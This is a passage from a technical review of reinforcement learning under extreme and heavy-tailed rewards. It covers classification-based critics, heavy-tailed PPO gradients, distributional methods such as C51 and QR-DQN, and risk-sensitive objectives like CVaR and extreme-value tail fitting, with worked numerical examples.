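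The range of the bins may also have contributed. With clipped Atari rewards, Sullivan and colleagues spread 255 bins from −1,000 to 1,000, about 8 apart. Without clipping or symlog, they used −15,000 to 15,000, which puts the bins about 118 apart. Returns of 20 and 30 then fall between the same two bins and differ only in their weights (0.17 and 0.25 on the upper bin). But a wide range cannot be the whole explanation, because Farebrother and colleagues' two-hot critic also lost to squared error with 51 bins from −10 to 10, 0.4 apart.

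A narrow range can work surprisingly well, even though it is another form of reward clipping that counts every return above the top bin as the top bin. With γ = 0.99 and clipped rewards, returns can reach 100, far above a limit of 10. In Breakout, Sullivan and colleagues found that even a range of 1 reduced performance only slightly.

The benefit of HL-Gauss may also depend on the learning algorithm. DQN's targets use the highest estimate at the next state, so they shift as the agent's choices change. When Farebrother and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset and estimated the value of the policy that had collected it, most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. It also disappeared in Atari games without random repetition of actions. PPO's critic evaluates the current policy instead of taking a maximum, so it might benefit less from HL-Gauss.

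Network size explains some results but not others. In a test on 63 variants of Asteroids, networks trained with squared error performed much worse as they grew beyond a medium size, while those trained with HL-Gauss kept improving slightly. The PPO experiments used networks of about one million parameters. However, Sullivan and colleagues also tried PPO with a 20-million-parameter network, and it did not work well.

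*Start Classifying* (2026) shows that a classification loss can help PPO. Its experiment trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 15.9% with squared error, 17.6% with two-hot encoding and 18.7% with HL-Gauss. One-hot encoding, which puts all the weight on the nearest bin, reached only 14.9%.

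The 2.7-point gap between one-hot and two-hot encoding is puzzling, because the two are almost identical if every target is exactly 0 or 1 and the bins span that range. Either the critic's targets also took values in between, or much of the gap is variation between training runs. The evidence for HL-Gauss is stronger than for two-hot encoding, because HL-Gauss also improved results with a second language model and produced better-calibrated estimates of success.

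*Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) lets the critic learn its lowest and highest bins during training, instead of having them set by hand. A range that is too narrow cuts off large returns, one that is too wide makes each bin coarse, and the best range changes as the policy improves. The method matched HL-Gauss with a fixed range on most control tasks and beat it on some, notably those with humanoid robots.

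*A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) places HL-Gauss bins at powers of two because its values span several orders of magnitude. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that naive use of categorical cross-entropy biases value estimates and proposes a version that preserves the mean.

None of these experiments tests classification on heavy-tailed rewards. Farebrother and colleagues added noise to rewards and found that HL-Gauss lost performance more slowly than squared error, but they drew the noise uniformly between 0 and an upper limit of at most 1, so it had no extreme values.

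### Heavy-tailed gradients from ordinary rewards

Extreme updates can also occur when the rewards are ordinary. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, measured the kurtosis of PPO's gradients on eight simulated robot tasks. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, and it is high when a few values are far from the rest. It can detect outliers in a finite sample, but it cannot prove that the distribution meets the mathematical definition of heavy-tailed.

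The gradients became more extreme as training went on. Dividing each gradient by its advantage removed the outliers, so the advantages were their source. The likelihood ratios cannot be the cause on the first gradient step for each batch, because every ratio is 1 at that step. The critic's estimates did not become more extreme during training, and the returns did so only slightly. Most of the extreme advantages were negative, apparently because the critic overestimated the value of some actions that turned out badly.

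On later steps, the ratios added outliers of their own. For policies that draw actions from normal distributions, the effect follows from a short calculation. If the old and new policies have the same mean but standard deviations σ_old and σ_new, with σ_new larger, the ratio has a power-law tail with index

σ_new² / (σ_new² − σ_old²).

If the new policy's standard deviation is 10% larger than the old policy's, the ratio's tail index is 5.8. If it is 50% larger, the tail index is 1.8, so the ratio has infinite variance whatever the rewards are.

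To see whether this harms learning, Garg and colleagues removed PPO's clipping and took more gradient steps on each batch. The ratios became more extreme, training became unstable and scores fell. Restoring the clipping counteracted the outliers from the ratios but left the extreme advantages in place. When they also clipped negative advantages, using a threshold tuned for each task, scores improved on five of the eight tasks.

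This asymmetric clipping would preserve the signal from a rare large reward but weaken the signal from a rare large loss. It suits tasks where extreme negative advantages come mostly from the critic's errors, but would be dangerous where they reflect real losses.

Garg and colleagues also replaced all of PPO's clipping with a median of means for gradients, which uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages. On seven of the eight tasks, this did significantly better than PPO without clipping and nearly as well as standard PPO. This supports the view that much of the benefit of clipping comes from controlling outliers.

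### Reward scaling and gradient clipping in PPO

Standard PPO code contains several other techniques that the original description barely mentions. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) lists them, including reward scaling, special network initialization and gradient clipping. Reward scaling divides rewards by a running estimate of the spread of their discounted sum. Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeds 0.5.

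The paper compares standard PPO with PPO-M, a version without any of these additions, and finds that many of them are necessary for PPO's claimed performance. A published PPO score therefore reflects more than the clipped objective. Because PPO-M lacks all of the additions at once, its results alone do not isolate the contribution of reward scaling.

Gradient clipping limits the size of an update without changing its direction. If one outlier accounts for most of a batch's gradient, the clipped update still points mostly in the outlier's direction, and the contributions of the other samples shrink with it. Under reward scaling, as with Pop-Art, a very large reward also weakens the learning signal from the ordinary rewards that follow.

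In an earlier experiment, reported in *ANS*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2018) isolated the effect of scale on the critic by multiplying its rewards by a constant and dividing its estimates by the same constant before they reached the policy. This leaves the best policy and the intended size of the policy updates unchanged. Yet the choice of constant could determine whether an agent learned a simulated robot task well or learned nothing.

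Smaller rewards could also hurt training. With a constant of 0.5, one agent failed to reach a satisfactory policy, and more of its network's units output zero for an entire batch, which stops them from learning. Wu and colleagues found that larger constants generally worked better for networks built from such units.

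## Distributional reinforcement learning in theory and on benchmarks

The critics described so far estimate the mean return of each state, while distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the return. Most distributional agents still choose the action with the highest mean return. How well they cope with extreme rewards depends largely on how they represent the distribution.

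### The distributional Bellman equation

Let Z(s,a) be the random return after action a in state s, so that its mean is Q(s,a). The distributional Bellman equation is

Z(s,a) ≗ R + γZ(S′,A′),

where R is the reward, S′ the next state and A′ the policy's action there. The sign ≗ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Suppose an action pays 1 and leads to a state where the return is 100 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the return from the action is 91 with probability 10% and 1 otherwise. An ordinary value function would record only the mean, which is 10.

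For a fixed policy, repeating this update makes any starting guess converge to the true distribution. The proof uses the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Each update shrinks the largest such distance to at most γ times its former size. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) states the result for distributions whose moments are all finite, which excludes power-law tails. But with the simplest form of the distance, the proof needs only finite means, so it also covers the earlier Pareto reward with mean 3.

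If the agent improves its policy as it learns, the means still converge but the distributions may not. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. The means are equal, so a tiny change in the estimates can switch the agent's choice. The predicted distribution for earlier states then jumps between a certain 0 and two equally likely values.

### C51: fixed returns with learned probabilities

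C51, a 2017 variant of DQN, takes its name from the 51 possible returns, or bins, to which it assigns probabilities. On Atari the bins run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. An update has four steps:

1. In the next state, find the action with the highest mean and take its 51 probabilities.
2. Multiply each bin's value by γ and add the reward, moving any result outside the range to the nearest end.
3. Split the probability of each shifted bin between the two nearest fixed bins, giving more to the closer one.
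4. Train the network towards the resulting probabilities with cross-entropy.

The third step, called the projection, splits the probability of each shifted bin between the two nearest fixed bins. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the bin at 4 moves to 4.96, so 60% of its probability goes to the bin at 4.8 and 40% to the one at 5.2. This keeps the mean at 4.96 but gives an outcome that was certain a standard deviation of 0.2. C51 applies this split to a whole distribution, while two-hot encoding applies it to a single target number. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) proves that sample-based learning of this kind converges.

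The projection preserves the mean only if the bins cover every possible return. C51 uses limits of ±10, chosen in preliminary experiments on games with clipped rewards. Even clipped rewards can add up to 100 at γ = 0.99, so two actions with returns of 40 and 60 would both appear to be worth 10. With unclipped rewards, the error can be far greater. The jackpot lever, which pays 1,000 on one pull in a hundred, appears to be worth 0.1 because each jackpot counts as 10, so the agent would prefer a lever that always pays 1.

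Widening C51's range of returns spaces its bins farther apart unless the agent uses more of them. For example, 51 bins spread evenly from −1,000 to 1,000 are 40 apart. No finite range covers an unbounded reward. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes C51 as unsuitable for practical use, partly because its range often needs readjusting for tasks with different reward sizes.

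### Quantile regression: fixed probabilities with learned returns

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues reversed the design. Their agent, QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns that go with them. The τ-quantile of a distribution is the value that an outcome falls below with probability τ. For each action, the network outputs N values θ₁ to θ_N, which estimate the quantiles at the levels

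τᵢ = (2i − 1) / (2N).

These levels are the midpoints of N equal slices of probability, and the average of the N values is the estimate of the mean. The Atari agent used N = 200.

To learn a quantile from outcomes Z, quantile regression repeats the update

θ ← θ + η·(τ − 1[Z < θ]),

where η is the learning rate and 1[Z < θ] is 1 if the outcome is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. For τ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, an outcome above the estimate raises it by 0.09 and one below lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when 10% of outcomes are above the estimate. The size of an outcome has no effect on the step.

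For each quantile j of the best next action, QR-DQN uses r + γθⱼ(s′,a′) as the outcome instead of the full observed return, and it averages the resulting updates. The learned values can take any value, so the method needs no preset range. The version that scored best on Atari also shrinks the steps when errors are below 1, which makes the loss smoother.

DQN already limited the influence of large errors by clipping them at 1. But when outcomes vary widely, a single estimate trained this way ends up near the median. Without reward clipping, the estimate for the jackpot lever would be about 0.01. The lever's 200 quantiles average exactly 10, because the top two, at levels 0.9925 and 0.9975, both equal 1,000. Learning many quantiles therefore lets an agent limit the size of each update while still including this jackpot in its estimate of the lever's value.

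Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fixed levels. The network in their agent, IQN, takes a level τ as an extra input and learns to output the matching quantile. The agent draws random levels for each update and averages several sampled quantiles when choosing an action. Its accuracy depends on the network's size and training instead of on N.

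A perfectly trained IQN would estimate the mean without systematic error, but its sampling would add noise because the exact quantile at a random level is equivalent to a random draw from the distribution. For the Pareto reward, an average of 100 sampled quantiles would therefore miss the mean by about 0.67, as an average of 100 real rewards does.

### Scores on Atari

Dabney and colleagues' QR-DQN experiments compared agents on 57 Atari games by each agent's best evaluation score during 200 million frames of training. The table gives human-normalized scores. The figures for IQN come from *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers 55 games.

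| Agent | Year | Mean score | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 228% | 79% | 24 |
| C51 | 2017 | 701% | 178% | 40 |
| QR-DQN | 2017 | 915% | 211% | 41 |
| IQN | 2018 | 1,112% | 218% | 39 |

The medians are more reliable than the means because a single game can dominate a mean. Correcting an evaluation error in one game, Atlantis, lowered C51's mean from 1,010% to 701% and left its median unchanged. QR-DQN also uses a different optimizer from DQN, Adam instead of RMSProp, so its gain over DQN may not come entirely from distributional learning.

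*Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) describes M-DQN, which does not learn a distribution, as outperforming C51. M-DQN adds a multiple of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability to the reward. In the paper's own tests on a set of small Atari-like games, this change seemed to improve DQN but not IQN.

These scores are weak evidence about how distributional methods handle extreme rewards, because Dabney and colleagues followed DQN's training procedure, which clips rewards. Atari games also have little inherent randomness, so neither extreme rewards nor randomness in the games explains the large gains.

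### Why learning a distribution helps

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why distributional methods perform better by comparing two learners given the same experience. One learned mean returns and the other learned distributions over fixed bins. They proved that if each learner stores its estimates in a table and the bins cover every possible return, the two learners' estimates of the mean are identical after every update. The distributional learner therefore chooses the same actions as the other, and its estimates of the mean vary just as much between runs.

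The proof works because the projection preserves the mean, and because moving a distribution a fraction η of the way towards its target moves its mean by the same fraction. These learners therefore have no protection against extreme rewards. In the first section's example, a reward of 1,000 raised an ordinary estimate from 10 to 109.9, and it would raise the mean of the learned distribution by the same amount.

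The equivalence also holds for some methods that compute the distribution as a linear function of fixed features. It fails for deep networks, which learn their own features. Lyle and colleagues tested this on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Acrobot, where it swings up a two-link pendulum. With fixed features, ordinary value learning was faster than the distributional methods and performed better when there were few features. With a two-layer neural network, C51 generally learned faster than DQN, although both reached the same final score on CartPole.

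Lyle and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from better learning in the network's earlier layers and from the softmax function that C51 uses to produce probabilities. Predicting a whole distribution may lead the network to learn more useful features than predicting a mean. Their proofs rule out several other explanations for methods with fixed bins, but the evidence for this explanation comes from two small tasks. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) likewise concludes that a better-behaved loss function cannot be the only reason for C51's performance. Its distributional method has a weaker guarantee than ordinary value learning in the linear case.

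Other distributional algorithms can have a provable statistical advantage. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, fit the distribution of costs by maximum likelihood, choosing the distribution under which the observed costs are most probable. The total cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1. If V\* is the lowest achievable average cost, regret over K episodes is of order

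√(K·V\*) + log K,

leaving out factors for the size of the problem. A standard bound grows as √K. For K = 10,000 and V\* = 0.01, the first term is 10, compared with 100 for the standard bound.

The advantage comes from the limit on costs. If a cost lies between 0 and 1, its square is no larger than the cost itself, so a small mean implies a small variance. But a cost of 1,000 that occurs once in a million episodes has a mean of only 0.001 and a variance of about 1, so the bound does not extend to heavy-tailed costs.

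Wang and colleagues' regret bound also takes many episodes to become informative. For one-step problems with two actions and a 1% chance of failure, the constants in their theorem make the bound exceed 21,000. Regret over K episodes cannot exceed K, so the theorem guarantees nothing for runs of 21,000 episodes or fewer. In experiments, their algorithm beat two rivals on three one-step tasks. One rival, FastCB, has a bound of the same order without learning a distribution, so distributional learning is not the only way to get one.

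### Quantile learning with heavy-tailed rewards

Lyle and colleagues' proofs do not cover quantile methods, which behave differently even in a table. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, studied the tabular version of QR-DQN as a way to estimate the mean return of a fixed policy. Its update for quantile i of state s is

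θᵢ(s) ← θᵢ(s) + η·(τᵢ − share of j for which r + γθⱼ(s′) < θᵢ(s)).

The bracket always lies between −1 and 1, so no reward can move an estimate by more than η. If η = 0.1 and all quantiles are near 10, a reward of 1,000 raises their average from 10 to 10.05 under the quantile update and to 109.9 under the ordinary update.

Small steps are a disadvantage when large rewards are typical. Suppose the reward is always 1,000 and the episode then ends. Starting from zero with η = 0.1, the ordinary update comes within 1% of the correct value after 44 rewards, while the average of the quantiles reaches only 500 after 10,000. A larger η speeds this up, but the best η depends on the scale of the rewards, so the method does not solve the problem of differences in scale between tasks.

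Rowland and colleagues compared quantile learning with ordinary learning in nine small environments, combining three kinds of transition with constant, normal and exponential rewards. They used 128 quantiles, tried many learning rates and repeated each run 1,000 times. After 1,000 updates, quantile learning had the lower error in the environments with exponential rewards and in those with constant rewards but random transitions. Ordinary learning was far better when neither rewards nor transitions were random.

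They then tested rewards from a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has a finite mean but infinite variance. Quantile learning again had a substantially lower error. This is direct evidence that it works well with heavy-tailed noise, but the noise was symmetric, as in Zhuang and Sui's experiments, so losing equal amounts from both tails would leave the mean unchanged. The exponential rewards were lopsided but light-tailed, and 128 quantiles underestimate their mean by only about 0.003. None of these tests included rewards that were both lopsided and heavy-tailed.

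Bounded steps do not fully explain the advantage of quantile learning. Rowland and colleagues tested a variant that also bounds its steps but uses only the mean from the next state, so it learns the randomness of a single transition. The variant generally had a higher error than full quantile learning and did worse than ordinary learning in several random environments. Its steps often varied several times as much as those of full quantile learning, because full quantile learning averages over all the next state's quantiles.

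### The part of the tail that quantiles miss

A finite set of quantiles does not determine the mean, so the method can converge to the wrong value. If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, Rowland and colleagues prove that the final error is at most

(R_max − R_min) / (2N(1−γ)²).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and N = 200, this is 0.25 at γ = 0.9, where the return can be at most 10, and 25 at γ = 0.99, where the return can be at most 100. They also prove that the error goes to zero as N grows whenever mean rewards are finite, but it may shrink slowly if the tails are heavy.

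The Pareto reward shows how slowly. Its quantile at level τ is (1−τ)^(−2/3). Ten midpoint quantiles are

1.03, 1.11, 1.21, 1.33, 1.49, 1.70, 2.01, 2.52, 3.54 and 7.37,

and their average is 2.33, although the true mean is 3. The last value stands for the highest tenth of rewards, whose average is really 13.9. This accounts for nearly all of the error. An agent that has learned these ten quantiles perfectly would prefer a lever that always pays 2.5, and more data would not change its choice.

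The table compares the estimate with the true mean for three levers, assuming that the agent has learned every quantile exactly.

| Number of quantiles | Pareto reward | 1,000 on one pull in 100 | 1,000 on one pull in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 2.71 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 10 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2.89 | 10 | 0.5 |
| True mean | 3 | 10 | 0.5 |

For the Pareto reward, halving the error takes eight times as many quantiles. For a jackpot of fixed size, the method in effect rounds the probability to the nearest multiple of 1/N, so it ignores any jackpot rarer than one in 2N pulls, which is one in 400 for QR-DQN. It also ignores rare losses. A lever that gives 10 on most pulls and loses 5,000 once in a thousand has a mean of about 5, but the estimate with 200 quantiles is 10.

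Rowland and colleagues found that tens of quantiles were generally enough in their environments, where 16 did about as well as 128. This does not hold for the Pareto reward, for which 16 quantiles give 2.43.

A biased estimate can still be better than a noisy one when data are scarce. With 128 exact quantiles, the error for the Pareto reward is 0.29, less than half the typical error of an average of 100 draws. The average's error keeps falling with more draws, however, and after a few thousand the average is more accurate than the quantile estimate.

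### Exploration based on the learned spread

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains why the spread of a learned distribution can fail as an exploration bonus. A wide spread might indicate an action worth trying, but early in training it reflects both randomness in the environment and the agent's ignorance. More data removes only the ignorance, so a bonus proportional to the spread keeps drawing the agent to noisy actions.

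They demonstrated this with ten levers. The best one had rewards with a standard deviation of 1, while the others had a standard deviation of 5. An agent that added a fixed multiple of the spread to each estimated mean kept choosing noisy levers and performed badly. Mavrin and colleagues therefore multiplied the spread by a factor that shrinks over time,

c·√(log t / t),

where t is the number of steps so far. With c = 1, a noisy lever's bonus exceeds the best lever's by 0.86 after 100 steps and by 0.12 after 10,000. This version did much better.

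The shrinking factor reduces the effect of chance, but it does not measure how little the agent knows about an action. It depends on the total number of steps, so it shrinks just as fast for an action the agent has hardly tried. The learned spread also cannot reveal a payoff that the agent has not yet seen. After 20 pulls of the jackpot lever, there is an 82% chance that every reward has been zero. In that case, the fitted distribution has no spread and the agent adds no bonus, although this is the lever that most needs further testing. A UCB algorithm would still have a wide error margin for it.

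Mavrin and colleagues' full method measures spread only in the upper half of the distribution. In a test with heavy-tailed lognormal rewards, this did significantly better than measuring spread across the whole distribution. The reason is unclear, because the best lever in that test had its long tail on the side of losses, so a bonus based on the upper half should have favoured the other levers.

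On 49 Atari games, with three runs per game, the full method improved on QR-DQN's cumulative reward by an average of 483%. Large gains in a few hard games, such as Venture, can dominate an average of percentages, but the median human-normalized score also rose significantly. In a driving simulator, the agent reached nearly optimal safety rewards twice as fast as QR-DQN.

### Distributional critics for language models

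When developers train a language model with PPO, the critic usually predicts one number at each token, the small unit of text the model produces at each step. Under the usual squared error, noise in the reward makes the critic's targets vary widely, which produces erratic gradients. *DVPO* (2025) instead uses a distributional critic for training with noisy rewards.

*DVPO* contrasts its approach with a pessimistic critic, which trains several value estimates and uses the lowest. Taking the minimum filters out anomalously high rewards, which steadies training but would also discard a rare, large reward that was real. The pessimistic critic's estimates also collapsed towards their lower bound, and *DVPO* argues that a policy trained on them cannot learn from promising opportunities.

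*DFPO* (2026) extends the advantage, which determines how strongly PPO reinforces each token, to quantiles of the return. At each quantile level, it adds the reward to the next state's discounted quantile and subtracts the current state's quantile. Suppose a step raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in three to two in three. With three quantiles, no discounting and a reward of 1 for success, the return's quantiles change from 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 1. The differences are 0, 1 and 0, which average one third, the same as the ordinary advantage.

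The averages always agree because the order of subtraction and averaging doesn't matter. A distributional critic can therefore change training only if it learns different means or passes information about the spread to the policy update.

If a task's only reward is 1 or 0 at the end, for a right or wrong answer, and there is no discounting, the probability of success determines the whole distribution of the return. *Start Classifying* changes how the critic represents and learns its targets but not the policy's objective. Binary rewards have no heavy tail, so any benefit from such a change is more likely to come from easier or more stable training of the critic. That would fit Lyle and colleagues' explanation of the gains on Atari.

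Rewards from a learned model can take many values, which gives a distributional critic more variation to model. But the critic cannot detect errors that the reward model makes consistently, because it learns a narrow distribution around the wrong value.

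## Experiments with risk-averse and risk-seeking objectives

Most of the distributional agents described so far learn how returns vary but choose actions by the mean. A risk-sensitive objective can assign different values to two policies with the same mean return. The objectives below do this deliberately, whereas it was a side effect of Pohlen and colleagues' compressed value estimates.

### Three objectives

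The mean–variance objective is E[G] − λ·Var(G), where G is the return and λ is a positive number. The variance term penalizes a return far above the mean as much as one equally far below it.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return over the worst fraction α of runs, so it depends only on the lower tail. Finance papers usually apply it to losses and give the level as 1−α, so their "CVaR at 99.9%" is the mean loss over the worst 0.1% of outcomes.

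The entropic objective is

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)].

When β is close to zero, the objective is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times the variance. A positive β gives extra weight to the upper tail, and a negative β gives extra weight to the lower tail. The objective approaches the maximum return as β goes to infinity and the minimum return as β goes to negative infinity.

The table shows all three applied to a lever that always gives 1, the jackpot lever, and the lever that gives 10 on most pulls but loses 5,000 once in a thousand.

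| Lever | Mean | Mean − 0.01 × variance | CVaR, worst 5% | Entropic, β = −0.01 | Entropic, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 on one pull in 100 | 10 | −89 | 0 | 1.0 | 540 |
| 10, or −5,000 once in 1,000 | 5.0 | −246 | −90 | −4,309 | 9.9 |

Mean–variance gives the jackpot lever a value of −89, even though that lever can never lose anything. The jackpot has no effect on the lever's CVaR. With positive β, the loss of 5,000 has little effect on the entropic objective, which gives that lever almost the same value as if it always gave 10.

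### Heavy tails make the entropic objective infinite

A return exceeds any level x with probability P(G > x), and each time it does, exp(βG) is at least e^(βx). Therefore

E[exp(βG)] ≥ e^(βx) · P(G > x).

By definition, when the upper tail is heavy, the right side grows without limit as x increases, for every positive β. The entropic objective is then infinite, so it cannot rank two policies that both have heavy upper tails. A negative β causes the same problem for heavy-tailed losses, because the objective is then minus infinity.

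An agent working from samples will still get a finite estimate, but it is meaningless. If the largest of n returns is M, the estimate always lies between M − (log n)/β and M. For the Pareto reward with mean 3, the largest of 1,000 draws is typically about 128, so with β = 1 the estimate is between 121 and 128. With a million draws, the estimate is typically close to 12,800.

The objective can be infinite even when the reward has a light tail. For an exponential reward with mean 3, it is finite only if β is below 1/3. Bounding the reward always makes the objective finite, but the bound may then determine its value. For example, capping the Pareto reward at one million gives an entropic value of about 999,979 at β = 1, although draws almost never reach the cap.

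The other objectives have weaker requirements. Mean–variance requires a finite variance, and CVaR requires only that the mean of the lower tail is finite. If losses follow the same Pareto distribution, the worst 5% average 22 and the worst 0.1% average 300. Both averages are finite, but they are hard to estimate from a reasonable number of runs.

### Learning from the worst runs

The standard way to train a policy for CVaR is a policy gradient that uses only the bad runs. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as follows:

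1. Run the current policy N times and record the returns.
2. Find the α-quantile q of those returns.
3. Discard every run with a return above q.
4. Weight the gradient of the log-probability of each remaining run's actions by its return minus q, and divide the sum by αN.

At α = 5%, a batch of 100 runs yields 5 usable ones. If q is the fifth-worst return, that run gets a weight of zero, which leaves four. At α = 1%, the batch yields only one run, and its weight is zero, so none remain. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst α of outcomes would reduce the gradient's variance to at most α times its usual value, which would make up for the discarded data.

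Because none of the weights is positive, the method makes actions from bad runs less likely but never directly reinforces actions from good runs.

### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues use a small maze to show how badly this can go. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes away a random number of points, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32. The expected loss per crossing is only 6.4 points, so the short path has the best mean return. But in the worst 5% of crossings the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the longer path is better for CVaR.

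The standard CVaR gradient learned neither path. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the runs in a batch, but none of those runs was among the worst 5%. In most training steps, all of the worst runs had wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target. Each had a return of −32, which was also the 5% quantile, so every weight in the gradient was zero and the policy stopped changing. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

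They also prove that escape is unlikely. Suppose a fraction b of runs, larger than α, shares the same worst return. The probability that the gradient recovers within n training steps is then at most

n · exp(−2N(b − α)²).

With α = 5%, b = 25% and 400 runs per batch, this probability is below one in ten million, even over a million steps. A larger batch makes the problem worse because the estimated quantile falls on the shared return more reliably.

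Their remedy, CeSoR, starts training with α = 1, which is ordinary training on the mean, and lowers α steadily to the target level over the first 80% of the steps. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions produce bad returns and makes them more common, for example by posting the guard more often. Importance weights correct for this oversampling, much as in Frank and colleagues' simulator.

In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when it used both the sampler and the schedule. With the sampler alone, it stayed blind to success. With the schedule alone, it learned the short path during the early, risk-neutral phase and kept to it.

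The second test was a driving game with α = 1%, in which the agent follows an erratic car that brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse than ordinary policy gradient even on CVaR, which it was meant to improve. The third test involved allocating servers to user requests. The standard method kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more at peak load.

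The experiments use small problems and small networks, but the mechanism is clear and the ablation supports it. In practice, CeSoR is limited by its need for some control over the training conditions. A company has that control when it chooses which roads its test cars drive on, but not when the condition it needs is a market crash.

### Fitting a tail too thin to sample

If nobody can produce more disasters, milder losses may still carry information about them. Extreme value theory shows that, for a broad class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, where ξ is 1 divided by the tail index if the tail is a power law. Once these are fitted, the mean of the worst fraction α of losses is approximately

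u + σ/(1−ξ) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], where s = P(loss > u)/α.

An agent can therefore fit a distribution to the worst 5% of its losses and extrapolate to the worst 0.1%. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, found that such estimates beat plain averaging for some distributions and used them in a bandit. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) applied the method to policy gradients. According to the paper, setting the threshold for the tail too low can produce a large bias, because the approximation only holds far out in the tail.

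Earlier versions estimated the gradient by changing one policy parameter at a time, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, compute it for all parameters at once by automatic differentiation. They tested this on a seller of a call option who adjusts a holding of the underlying stock on 63 trading days. The stock starts at 100 and the option pays out only above 140, so the danger is a rare upward jump. The goal was to minimize the mean of the worst 0.1% of losses, which is only about 50 losses in 50,000 simulated price paths.

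Across four training runs, the objective with the fitted tail lowered the validation CVaR faster than plain averaging for about the first 15 of 50 passes through the data, but the two were level after about 20 passes. Both policies had a mean hedging error of −1.31 on 100,000 ordinary test paths, where positive errors are losses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested both on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of markets where the option pays out most. The policy trained with the fitted tail had a mean error of 10.03 and a largest error of 84, while the policy trained without it had a mean error of 17.49 and a largest error of 114. The advantage persisted for training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths.

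That improvement helps in a specific kind of crisis but doesn't reduce overall tail risk. The 3,000 paths are extreme for the option, but a policy's worst losses may occur on other paths. The two policies performed about equally on the quantity both were trained to minimize.

The method also has a blind spot for the heaviest tails. It estimates the shape from the mean and variance of the excesses as

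ξ = ½ − (mean²)/(2 × variance),

which is always below ½. A power law with infinite variance has a ξ above ½, so the fit will always treat its tail as thinner than it is. For the Pareto losses above, with the threshold at the worst 5%, the method would estimate the mean of the worst 0.1% at about 200 even with unlimited data. The true figure is 300. No fit, whatever its formula, can extrapolate to a disaster with a separate cause that has left no trace in milder losses.

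### When only the best result counts

Risk-seeking objectives suit searches that need only one good result. A chemist looking for a drug candidate can accept a thousand useless molecules if one works. Training to maximise mean reward is a poor fit for this goal, because it can favour a policy that reliably produces mediocre molecules over one that usually fails but occasionally succeeds.

*Deep symbolic regression* (Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to finding the formula behind a set of data points. A network generates candidate formulas, and each one's reward is 1/(1 + error), where the error is divided by the spread of the data. The reward therefore lies between 0 and 1 however badly a formula fits. The paper's risk-seeking gradient is like the CVaR gradient but uses the best returns instead of the worst. It keeps only a chosen top fraction of each batch and reinforces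 each formula in that fraction in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the cutoff.

An experiment compared a risk-seeking policy gradient with a standard one on 12 benchmark formulas, with 100 seeds each and two million candidates per run. The risk-seeking version recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs and the standard version in 46.7%. For the polynomial x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, the rates were 100% and 1%. Both versions failed on one of the 12 formulas in every run.

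On the benchmark that Petersen and colleagues examined most closely, recovering √x, the risk-seeking gradient ended with a better top fraction of the batch and a better single formula than the standard gradient, but a lower mean reward across the whole batch. This is strong evidence that the training objective caused the difference, because nothing else differed between the two versions. However, the reward was bounded, so the experiment did not test heavy-tailed rewards.

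### Training for the best of k answers

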